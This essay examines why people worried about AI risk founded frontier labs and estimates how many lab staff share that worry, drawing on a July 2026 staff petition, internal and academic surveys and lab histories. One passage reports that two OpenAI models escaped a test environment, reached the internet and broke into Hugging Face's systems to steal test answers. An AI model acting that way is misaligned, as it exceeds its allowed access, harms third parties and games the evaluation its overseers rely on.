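Seven former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, who had played a key role in developing the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela became president. The founders published less about their reasons at the time than Altman had in 2015, so most of the evidence comes from what they and their former colleagues have said since.

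The usual account is that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because it did not take safety seriously enough. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, the journalist Keach Hagey found plenty of evidence for this, but also found years of slights and power struggles. Brockman was willing to discuss selling AGI to governments, including the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, and Amodei found the idea completely unacceptable. Amodei also tried to keep Brockman away from the language models and resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

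Distrust of Altman was a recurring part of the quarrel. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that both Amodei and Sutskever wrote memos accusing him of deception and manipulation. Amodei's notes describe a meeting at which Altman told the Amodei siblings he had heard they were plotting a coup. Altman remembers accusing them only of "political behavior".

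An outsider can't tell how much of these grievances came from concern about safety and how much from ego. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone has good reason to care whether the head of the lab tells the truth, but someone who feels overlooked also has a reason to find the boss untrustworthy. Amodei has a hopeful motive as well. He names his father's death from a disease in 2006 as a driving force behind his views on AI, and he rejects the label of doomer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*.

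Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two years after the company was founded, argues that a lab that cares about safety has to work at or near the frontier. On its account, the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers need such systems to study them. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers also need to see how a method's behaviour changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them will produce convincing proof.

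Legg's chicken-and-egg argument had become a business plan. The argument doesn't justify a new company by itself, because safety researchers could in principle study an existing lab's models, as Amodei's group had been doing at OpenAI. To justify leaving, they also had to believe that OpenAI would not let them do the work properly or would not act on what they found.

Anthropic acknowledges the main objection, that research meant to make AI safe could hasten the release of dangerous systems. It also promises that if AI safety proves unsolvable, it will gather the evidence and warn the world. That would be difficult, because the company would have to call for a halt to building the technology that pays for its research.

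In a later statement, Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted the statement in December 2025 while mocking the company for its work with the American military.

### Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Other founders of OpenAI started two later labs. Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, left OpenAI the following May and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with two partners. They promised to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They added the premise that commercial pressure makes labs careless, so a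 lab with patient investors and no products could be careful.

Of all these founders, Musk shows the widest gap between what he warned against and what he built. He registered xAI in March 2023, the month he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. A pause would also have helped a latecomer such as xAI catch up. He said he would build an AI devoted to seeking the truth, which would spare humanity because it would find people interesting. Few safety researchers found this persuasive. Musk had also often said he feared AI in the hands of a large corporation, and the online *Book review* remarks on how strange this reads now that he has merged his AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate.

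### The premises that fear needs

Altman's two premises, that AI was coming anyway and that his group would handle it better, justify a new lab only if its entry doesn't make the overall race more dangerous. Founders discuss this condition less often.

Founders who are more careful than their rivals can still increase the overall risk if their lab makes everyone hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless rival builds superhuman AI first and 10% if the worried founders do. If the founders have a one-in-four chance of getting there first, starting a lab lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. But if the added competition raises both figures by three percentage points, the overall risk becomes 20.5%, slightly higher than if they hadn't started the lab.

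The premise that AI is coming anyway also becomes truer each time someone starts a lab because of it. In 2015 Altman pointed to Google. A founder in 2021 could point to Google and OpenAI, and a founder in 2024 to half a dozen companies. They were right about the competition, but each new lab gave later founders another competitor to cite.

The premise that worried founders would handle AI better has held up less well. These founders mostly distrusted labs that other worried people had started. Musk and Altman wanted to protect the world from DeepMind, whose chief scientist, Legg, ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. Amodei and Sutskever then came to distrust Altman, who had called AI the greatest threat to humanity's existence. If worrying about AI made people trustworthy with it, those who knew these founders best should have been the least eager to start a competitor. They may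 have had good reasons to leave, but in that case a founder's fear is a poor guarantee of a lab's conduct. The unilateralist's curse also suggests that the worried people who start labs are those who think most highly of their own plans.

### Whether the founders made the worry up

Many people still suspect that AI companies invented the danger to attract money and attention. Kleinman notes in *Why the AI industry is the real winner of the Musk-Altman trial* that some people dismissed Anthropic's warning about its Claude Mythos model's hacking abilities as hype, while others saw it as a turning point.

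People were worried about AI risk before DeepMind existed, so this account of where the fear came from is false. In 2008 Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, tried to contact the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for a clearer explanation of why someone should spend their career on AI risk. In 2009 she spent a few months with people near San Francisco who were already worried about it. She remembers about twenty of them locally, and many more commenting on the relevant blogs.

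AI risk research also had little funding. The institutes that studied it each ran on about $1 million a year, according to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell in August 2015. Facebook verbally offered Zaremba more than that.

Some founders' concern is easier to believe than others' because of when they voiced it. Legg was talking about extinction when doing so would have impressed hardly anyone. By the time Altman wrote his posts, the fear had become fashionable. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts that *Superintelligence*, a dense book on the danger by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, became a best-seller in 2014. Altman recommended the book to his readers. Musk was already warning about AI in public, so Altman's private emails to him are weaker evidence of sincerity than they look. Altman was asking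 a rich man for help and knew what frightened him.

Concern about AI risk did help founders raise money, mostly from people who already shared it. Musk was OpenAI's best-known early donor. In 2017 Altman reported that Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation Open Philanthropy, disliked the planned move to a for-profit company and might give more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. These backers' concern had not come from the founders they funded. A founder could have faked concern to win their support, but they were far more likely than ordinary investors to notice.

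The founders also haven't always talked up the danger when it might have helped them. In "Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status?", an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Altman did not mention the threat to humanity's existence when he addressed Congress in 2023, though he listed risks such as privacy, disinformation and children's safety. They conclude that the labs routinely play the danger down. Altman may have been adjusting his message to his audience in both years, which would make him an unreliable witness to his own beliefs but wouldn't mean he invented the fear.

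What founders do is better evidence of their concern than what they say. Anthropic says that it trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, before Anthropic had released a chatbot. If Claude was ready to sell, a company that only pretended to worry would have had a strong commercial reason to release it. But holding it back also suited a small firm that was not yet equipped to serve millions of customers.

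Yudkowsky and Soares add that executives' motives have no bearing on whether the machines are dangerous. That is right, but motives do bear on whether fear leads people to build AI. The best-documented founders seem to have been both worried and ambitious. Someone who was only worried would have written a book or joined an institute. Ambition alone doesn't explain their choice either, because there were easier ways to get rich in 2010 or 2015.

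### Founders who weren't worried, and worried people who didn't build

Some people started AI labs without being worried about AI. Researchers at Google started Google Brain in 2011, and it merged with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. One of Google Brain's founders, Andrew Ng, compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Facebook, now Meta, set up its AI group in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has ridiculed the idea of extinction by AI for years. In 2016 a New York Times journalist told Musk's office that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and the supposed danger far-fetched.

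Mistral and DeepSeek followed in 2023. Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed talk of AGI as almost religious. Liang Wenfeng, the hedge-fund manager behind DeepSeek, has said he was motivated by curiosity and a wish to see China invent technology rather than copy it.

The timing of these cases fits the idea that belief in powerful AI, more than fear of it, leads people to found labs. In 2010 most investors and many researchers thought human-level AI was a fantasy. Anyone who set out to build it had to believe it was possible fairly soon, and people who believed that had usually also come across the arguments that it was dangerous. After ChatGPT, nobody needed an unusual belief to see that a large language model was worth building, and people who weren't worried about AI started labs too.

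Other people who worried about AI refused to build it. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI himself, but his growing fear led him to abandon that goal. He and Soares write that before OpenAI existed, they told Altman and Musk that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger. This is their own account, written afterward, but it matches positions they held in public. By that account, founders of two leading labs had heard the case against building from people who shared their fear.

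Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became worried about AI only after decades of work on the neural networks that modern AI depends on. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and he has not started a company since. Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention because the harm could be so large. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to design an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

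LawZero is a partial exception to the refusals, since Bengio is still building AI. He accepts that safety needs technical work, but not that it needs a commercial lab racing at the frontier. Hinton and Bengio were also famous and near or past the usual retirement age, so they had less to lose by refusing than a thirty-year-old researcher would have. Still, their cases show that worry can lead people away from frontier AI work as well as into it.

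The people who built AI and those who refused differed more clearly in whether they thought it could be stopped than in how much they feared it. Altman thought nobody could stop AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop it and think they could. The level of fear does not explain the split, since Legg's range went up to 50%, far above the 10% chance of extinction that Hinton has called reasonable.

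### What a handful of founders can show

These histories show that a person's fear of AI can lead them, through a chain of reasoning, to found an AI lab. Altman published his warning in February and proposed the lab in May. The histories don't show how often this happens. Altman and Amodei are well known because their companies succeeded, while worried people who ran out of money trying to start a lab, or who considered it and decided against it, left little record.

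A count of labs can settle little, because the joining ratio also depends on what share of the people able to found a lab were worried. Worried people led the founding of five of the nine groups described here (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and xAI). The other four were Google Brain, Meta's group, Mistral and DeepSeek. If 10% of the people able to found a lab were worried, the ratio is about 11. If half were, it is only 1.25. Either share is possible. When Grace surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. So half of them put it at 5% or more, and whether they count as worried depends on how high a chance the definition requires.

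The five labs whose founders worried about AI did not start independently. Musk and Altman started OpenAI in response to DeepMind. The founders of Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and xAI had all worked at OpenAI or funded it, and Amodei had read drafts of Altman's posts before OpenAI was founded. It is uncertain whether any of the other four labs would exist without DeepMind, so the five are closer to one case and its consequences than to five separate cases. A single chance event, such as Thiel refusing to fund Legg and Hassabis, might have completely changed the number of such labs.

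A better test would start with the worried people rather than the labs. Grace's twenty or so acquaintances from 2009 are one such group, and the audience at that year's Singularity Institute conference would be a larger one. A researcher could trace where these people worked over the next fifteen years, do the same for people at an ordinary machine-learning conference, and compare how often the worried people and the conference attendees went on to build AI.

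## How many frontier lab staff are worried

There are too few founders for a percentage to be meaningful, but the three leading labs employ well over 10,000 people. The available percentages mostly measure things related to worry rather than worry itself. More than a thousand employees signed a petition about the speed of AI progress, and Anthropic's staff told the company what they expect AI to be able to do by 2030. Surveys about human extinction were mostly answered by researchers outside these labs.

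### The July 2026 statement

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

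The statement's signatories include Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz found only SpaceX, which now owns xAI, conspicuously missing.

The count rose for a few days and then slowed. Mowshowitz gave it as 1,224 the day after the launch. It was 1,273 on 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), and 1,324 on 2 August, according to Willison (2026). About 86% of the 1,324 had signed by the end of the first day, so the organisers had probably collected most of the names in private. A missing name could therefore mean that someone read the statement and refused to sign, or that they never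 received the link.

On the evening of the launch, the privacy researcher Andrew Trask divided the signatures from each lab by the number of people who gave that lab as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the results:

| Lab | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

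In total, that is 1,095 people out of 26,259, or about 4%. These figures don't show either that 96% of lab staff aren't worried or that one in ten people at Anthropic is frightened enough to petition the government.

The headcounts are a weak point because LinkedIn relies on what people put in their profiles, so its totals can include contractors and people who have left. OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March and was aiming for 8,000 by the end of the year, which makes 10,473 in July look far too high. If the true number was 6,000, then 5.8% of OpenAI's staff signed. For Google DeepMind, Trask also seems to have divided signatures from all of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone, which would make DeepMind's share too high. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on launch day in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. Nearly all the signatories from Google gave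 their employer simply as Google, and one of them is a security officer at Google Cloud.

The percentage of all staff who signed is also a poor measure of concern among the people who build the models. The signatories include recruiters and account executives, but most of those who gave a job title do technical work. If, to use invented numbers, 2,000 people at Anthropic did technical work and 450 of them signed, the share among technical staff would be 22.5%, more than twice the share for the whole company.

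### What a signature means

Some signatories were certainly worried. The launch-day list includes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, and Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks, Drake Thomas and OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, all of whom voiced their fears in public that September. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that the race towards self-improving AI is "deadly" and that people must coordinate to slow it down if they are to survive.

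Other signatories are much calmer. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but that having no plan for one would be negligent. One of his colleagues signed but said he opposes stopping and looks forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" alongside superintelligent machines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they don't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

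The statement's wording makes this mixture possible, because it mentions "emerging risks" but never extinction. Mowshowitz considers the vagueness deliberate and wise, since a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatories and fewer important ones. Nate Soares complained that an ordinary reader will take "emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies' computers, while many signatories mean machines that replace humanity. If he is right about the signatories, the statement understates their fear, but a signature alone doesn't show which risk the person had in mind.

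Many worried employees presumably didn't sign. Some may distrust the American government or dislike petitions, and others may have thought this one was too weak to sign. The number of signatures is therefore an unreliable measure of how many employees are worried, and could be too high or too low. There could easily be several times as many worried employees who didn't sign as worried employees who did.

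The signatures also show how staff felt in July 2026, which may be quite different from how they felt when they applied. A week or so before they signed, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports that this alarmed people throughout the industry. Geoff Penington, who works at OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. He seems to have changed his mind on the job.

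Marks has said that concern at Anthropic rises with rank, and the list seems to support this, since far more than 4% of the best-known people in the industry signed. But Mowshowitz suspects that the organisers concentrated on senior people. In that case, senior people would be overrepresented on the list even if junior staff were just as worried.

### Why Anthropic's staff signed most often

The differences between the labs are more informative than any single percentage. If one in five worried employees signed at each lab, and nobody else did, then 49% of Anthropic's staff were worried, compared with 17% of OpenAI's and 10% of Google DeepMind's. If one in three signed, the figures drop to 29%, 10% and 6%. The percentages depend on the assumed signing rate, but as long as that rate is the same at every lab, Anthropic's share is about five times Google DeepMind's.

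Worried employees probably didn't sign at the same rate everywhere, though. Anthropic's chief executive signed the petition and the company supported it, so signing was safe for employees there and might even have looked good. Google hadn't endorsed it. A signature from a Google employee may therefore be better evidence of worry than one from an Anthropic employee, and the true gap between the two labs may be smaller than five to one.

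Employer approval can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI also endorsed the statement, yet Anthropic's share was three times as high, or 1.7 times as high if OpenAI had only 6,000 staff. Not all the signatories were trying to please a manager either, since 267 of the first 1,134, nearly a quarter, kept their names off the public list, according to akrolsmir's copy.

Social ties may explain some of the rest. Petitions like this spread among people who know each other, and Anthropic hired most of its first employees from the AI safety community, where such petitions are familiar. Its staff would therefore be more likely to sign at a given level of worry.

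The signatures therefore suggest that worried people are unevenly spread among the labs, with the most at Anthropic. They are much weaker evidence about whether worried people are more likely than others to work at a frontier lab at all. Worried researchers who have already decided to join one might well choose the lab with the best reputation for safety, which would produce the same pattern even if worry had no effect on their decision to join a lab.

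### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic's own survey is better designed than a petition, but it measures what people expect of AI rather than how worried they are. Sacher and colleagues put mostly the same questions to the company's staff and to American adults in August 2026. Park (2026) describes the method in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the results. The staff poll ran from 9 to 12 August and drew 1,334 replies, about a quarter of the workforce by LinkedIn's count, with every department represented. The pollster Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. The staff's answers were not weighted, so departments with higher response rates count for more than they should.

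The survey covered what AI will be able to do, how quickly companies will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and how easily people who lose their jobs will find others. It did not cover the chance of extinction. Among the staff, 91% expect a Nobel-level discovery from AI by 2030, compared with 39% of the public, but a person who expects this might be delighted, terrified or both.

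The two groups disagree mostly about the future. They gave similar answers about what AI can do now, but working Americans thought on average that AI would be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff said 75%. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues infer that the staff differ from the public in their experience of AI rather than in their theory of the economy. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public.

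If the paper is right, socialisation shaped much of what the staff expect, but the poll didn't ask what anyone had believed before being hired. Expectations can also change quickly. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%, according to Park, though some of that rise may be sampling noise. Still, an opinion from August 2026 is poor evidence of what an engineer thought when applying for a job in 2023.

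The survey does help show how much of the joining ratio a shared cause could produce. Suppose again that 40% of people who expect powerful AI soon are worried, compared with 2.5% of everyone else, and that worry has no effect on who joins. If 91% of staff and 39% of the people qualified to join expect powerful AI soon, then about 37% of staff and 17% of qualified people are worried. The joining ratio would then be 2.8, entirely because of the difference in expectations.

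That figure is too high because the 39% comes from the general public, and AI researchers differ from the public in much the same way that Anthropic's staff do. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based partly on a survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, found that the public and the experts differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions. If 70% of qualified researchers expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the same calculation gives a ratio of only 1.4. A shared cause could explain a modest amount of sorting, but it probably couldn't explain a joining ratio of 5.

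### AI researchers outside the labs

Whether the labs' staff are unusually worried depends on how worried other AI researchers are. The largest survey dates from 2023, when Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

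The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in Grace's 2016 survey, so the typical researcher's answer had hardly changed in seven years, although the two questions were worded differently. The 2023 results predate most of the progress that lab staff describe as frightening, so they are now a historical baseline.

Whether a median of 5% means that most researchers aren't worried depends on where one draws the line. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that roughly 40% of respondents to Grace's survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Hubinger, an Anthropic employee whose estimate startled people in September 2026, also put the chance above 10%, though his estimate covered only the next ten years and theirs had no time limit. Estimates as high as his may therefore be fairly common in the field.

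AI researchers in general are also a self-selected group. Kestin and Soares suggest that career choice could bias researchers' answers downwards, since people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid working on it. A survey of conference authors misses these people. If they could have become AI researchers but refused out of worry, comparing lab staff with other researchers leaves them out and so makes the joining ratio look too high.

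Field's own survey comes closer to the relevant comparison, because it separates academics from people in industry and from AI safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

As one would expect, safety researchers were much less likely than the other groups to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry respondents. Industry respondents were slightly less likely than academics to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, averaging 3.71 compared with 3.95. Taken at face value, the difference between industry and academic respondents goes against the idea that worry draws people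 into industry.

But the industry group contained only about 14 people, and the safety group seven or eight. Their answers were so scattered that a gap of 0.3 points between industry and academia could easily be chance. Industry also includes far more than the frontier labs. An engineer who builds recommendation systems for an online shop would count, but is unlikely to have taken that job out of fear of extinction.

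Field's results on knowledge are more useful because they draw on the whole sample. He asked how well respondents knew several AI safety ideas, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. In his table, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. In his abstract, he reports that just 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit the table. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about AI safety ideas.

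Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would be a good start in persuading sceptics. That may be right, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety, and the survey can't show whether the worry or the reading came first. The same problem arises inside the labs. Someone who joins Anthropic will probably hear about instrumental convergence within weeks, so familiarity could be an effect of the job. An applicant who already knows the idea has probably spent time reading what the AI safety community writes. Asking applicants what they had read would be a less obvious and harder to fake test than asking whether they were afraid.

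### A worried audience at Harvard

A public talk at Harvard in March 2026 shows how far a self-selected group can differ from the people around it. Soares spent 13 minutes summarizing the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them anonymously answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

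Kestin and Soares adapted their main question from the 2023 survey. Before Soares's talk, the median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%, and the mean was 50.5%, so this audience put the risk about ten times as high as the median AI researcher had. The question differed a little, because it told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, and there had been three more years of progress. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who choose to attend a talk with such a title are unlikely to be typical.

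The audience at this talk was a poor guide to opinion at Harvard. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Harvard's undergraduate association surveyed 273 students in 2024, about 40% agreed with the same statement. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed.

These percentages can go into the formula for the joining ratio, with attending the talk in place of joining a lab. People who agreed with the sentence were about 6 times as likely to attend as people who didn't if the comparison group is American voters, and about 20 times as likely if it is Harvard undergraduates. Neither group really fits, since only four of the 89 were undergraduates and most were older people who worked outside universities or had retired. Both ratios indicate strong sorting, but its estimated size depends heavily on the comparison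 group.

The talk raised the audience's mean estimate by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, which is much smaller than the 34-point gap between the audience and the AI researchers before the talk. Newcomers' estimates moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

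The talk is weak evidence that sorting matters more than persuasion in the labs too. An hour's conversation is a poor guide to the effect of years of work among worried colleagues, and many of the people who came had already heard the arguments. Some of the change measured at the talk may also have been politeness towards the speaker, or may reflect who stayed to answer the second survey. The 40 people who answered only the first might have been the ones who weren't convinced.

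Much of the evidence about lab staff comes from self-selected groups, such as people who post warnings on X or sign petitions. Their opinions are real, but they don't show what colleagues who did neither think.

### The joining ratio these figures allow

Given the survey data, a fairly natural definition of a worried person is someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Roughly 40% of the researchers in the 2023 survey met that standard. The share may be higher now. The true 2023 share may also have been lower than the survey found, if worried researchers were more likely to respond.

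No comparable figure exists for the labs. If every signatory was worried, the signatures give a rough minimum of 10% for the share of Anthropic staff who are worried, but the true share could be several times that. The table shows the joining ratio for a range of guesses.

| Worried share of lab recruits | If 20% of comparable researchers are worried | If 40% are | If 60% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
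| 40% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 16.0 | 6.0 | 2.7 |

The evidence can't rule out most of the values in this table. The middle column is the most plausible because it is based on the only large survey. Coxon and Anna Wang have described fear as common among their colleagues, which would be consistent with 40% to 60% of research staff being worried, though both may mostly know people who think as they do. In the middle column, that range gives a joining ratio between 1 and 2.3. If sales staff are less worried, the ratio for the whole workforce would be lower.

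Even this range holds only if today's worried employees were already worried when they joined. Suppose 60% of a lab's researchers are worried now, but a third of those became worried on the job. Then only 40% were worried when they joined, the same as in the field at large, so the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1 and a moderate amount of socialisation explains all the apparent sorting.

The best guess for the three labs together is therefore a ratio somewhat above 1, perhaps between 1 and 3, though a ratio slightly below 1 would not be surprising. Anthropic's ratio is probably higher, because its staff signed the July statement at a far higher rate than staff at the other two labs. A ratio of 5 or even 10 is plausible for its early research staff, who came largely from the AI safety community.

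We lack data on what people believed before a lab hired them. Applicants might tell a lab what it wanted to hear, so records made for another purpose would be better, and some may already exist. The researchers who ran the 2023 survey could check which of the 1,321 people who answered the extinction question have since joined a frontier lab, if the answers can still be linked to names and the respondents agree.

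Suppose 5% of these researchers, or 66 people, have joined a frontier lab. If worry made no difference to who joined, about 26 of the 66 should have put the risk above 10% in 2023. If worried researchers were twice as likely to join, about 38 should have. A difference of 12 people is unlikely to be due to chance, so a sample of 66 would be large enough to distinguish the two cases. The 2023 survey also asked when AI would outperform people, so its data could be used to test whether expecting this soon makes people more likely both to worry and to join.

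## Who leaves, who stays and who works outside

The share of a lab's staff who worry about AI risk keeps changing as people join, resign and change their minds. Many of the worried staff had help getting into the labs, much of it from donors who wanted powerful institutions to take the danger seriously.

### Routes into the labs

Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants to persuade elite institutions to worry about extinction from AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the money created a pipeline of people into jobs at AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The labs paid best and had the models that safety researchers most wanted to study.

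Two of these donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also invested early in Anthropic, so they were helping to train safety researchers while owning part of a company that hired them. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had already granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith both later went to work at Anthropic.

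Career advice steered individuals the same way. 80,000 Hours, which two effective altruists started in Oxford in 2011, advises people on which jobs do the most good and has long put AI risk near the top of its list. Its job board includes jobs at the labs as well as in charities and government. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, publicly asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing jobs at OpenAI. The organization kept listing some that it thought useful for safety.

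The best-known training programme, MATS, pairs each newcomer with an experienced researcher for about ten weeks. Mentors have included lab employees such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, so a good student can finish the programme already known to a future employer. MATS said in 2025 that about 80% of its earlier participants were working on AI safety and about 10% had helped to start an organisation. The 80% includes both people on labs' safety teams and people at groups that criticise labs, so it doesn't show how many graduates joined labs.

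AI safety is a small field. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked its growth on LessWrong, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked in it full-time, roughly 600 of them in technical research. Any figure for how many safety researchers now work inside the labs is a guess. If one in twenty of the 10,000 to 20,000 people at the three leading labs does safety research, there are 500 to 1,000 of them, close to McAleese's estimate for the entire field a year earlier. A lab can also change the number quickly by reassigning staff. Zarkesh (2026), a former team leader at Anthropic, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company recently moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

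### From forty people to five thousand

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls about forty people working on two floors of an ugly office building when he joined the company in late 2022. At lunch one day, someone remarked that they had all come because they were worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and after an awkward pause the conversation moved on. When the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder complained on Slack that they weren't there to get rich and that he would rather serve rice and beans.

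Vendrov wrote these scenes down from memory almost four years later, and warns that they show one junior employee's experience. They still suggest that worry about AI risk was the expected motive at Anthropic, but that even then not everyone shared it.

By November 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees. Growing from 40 to 5,000 takes about seven doublings, or one every seven months over that period. If a company grows steadily at that pace and nobody leaves, half its staff have been there for less than seven months. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026), which is rough but believable given this growth rate. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, more than three years after the company began, and still counts as an early employee.

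After growth like this, the first recruits' views have little effect on the overall share of staff who are worried about AI risk. To use invented figures, if 36 of the original 40 were worried and 30% of the next 4,960 recruits were, the worried share would drop from 90% to 30.5%, even if nobody resigned or changed their mind. The first 40 could still have a lot of influence if they ended up running the company.

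Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

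Zarkesh's explanation for this hardly involves the newcomers. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and each compromise that keeps it ahead becomes easier to defend. Leaders who were worried about AI risk from the start could come to accept these compromises even if everyone they hired shared their worry. Zarkesh also credits the company with real sacrifices, such as letting outside evaluators work inside it and delaying its next big pretraining run.

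Some old allies no longer give Anthropic such credit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on having AI build more powerful AI on its own. Jacob Coxon spoke at the protest. A company spokesperson replied to critics that Anthropic had tried to make AI firms compete on safety and remained true to that aim.

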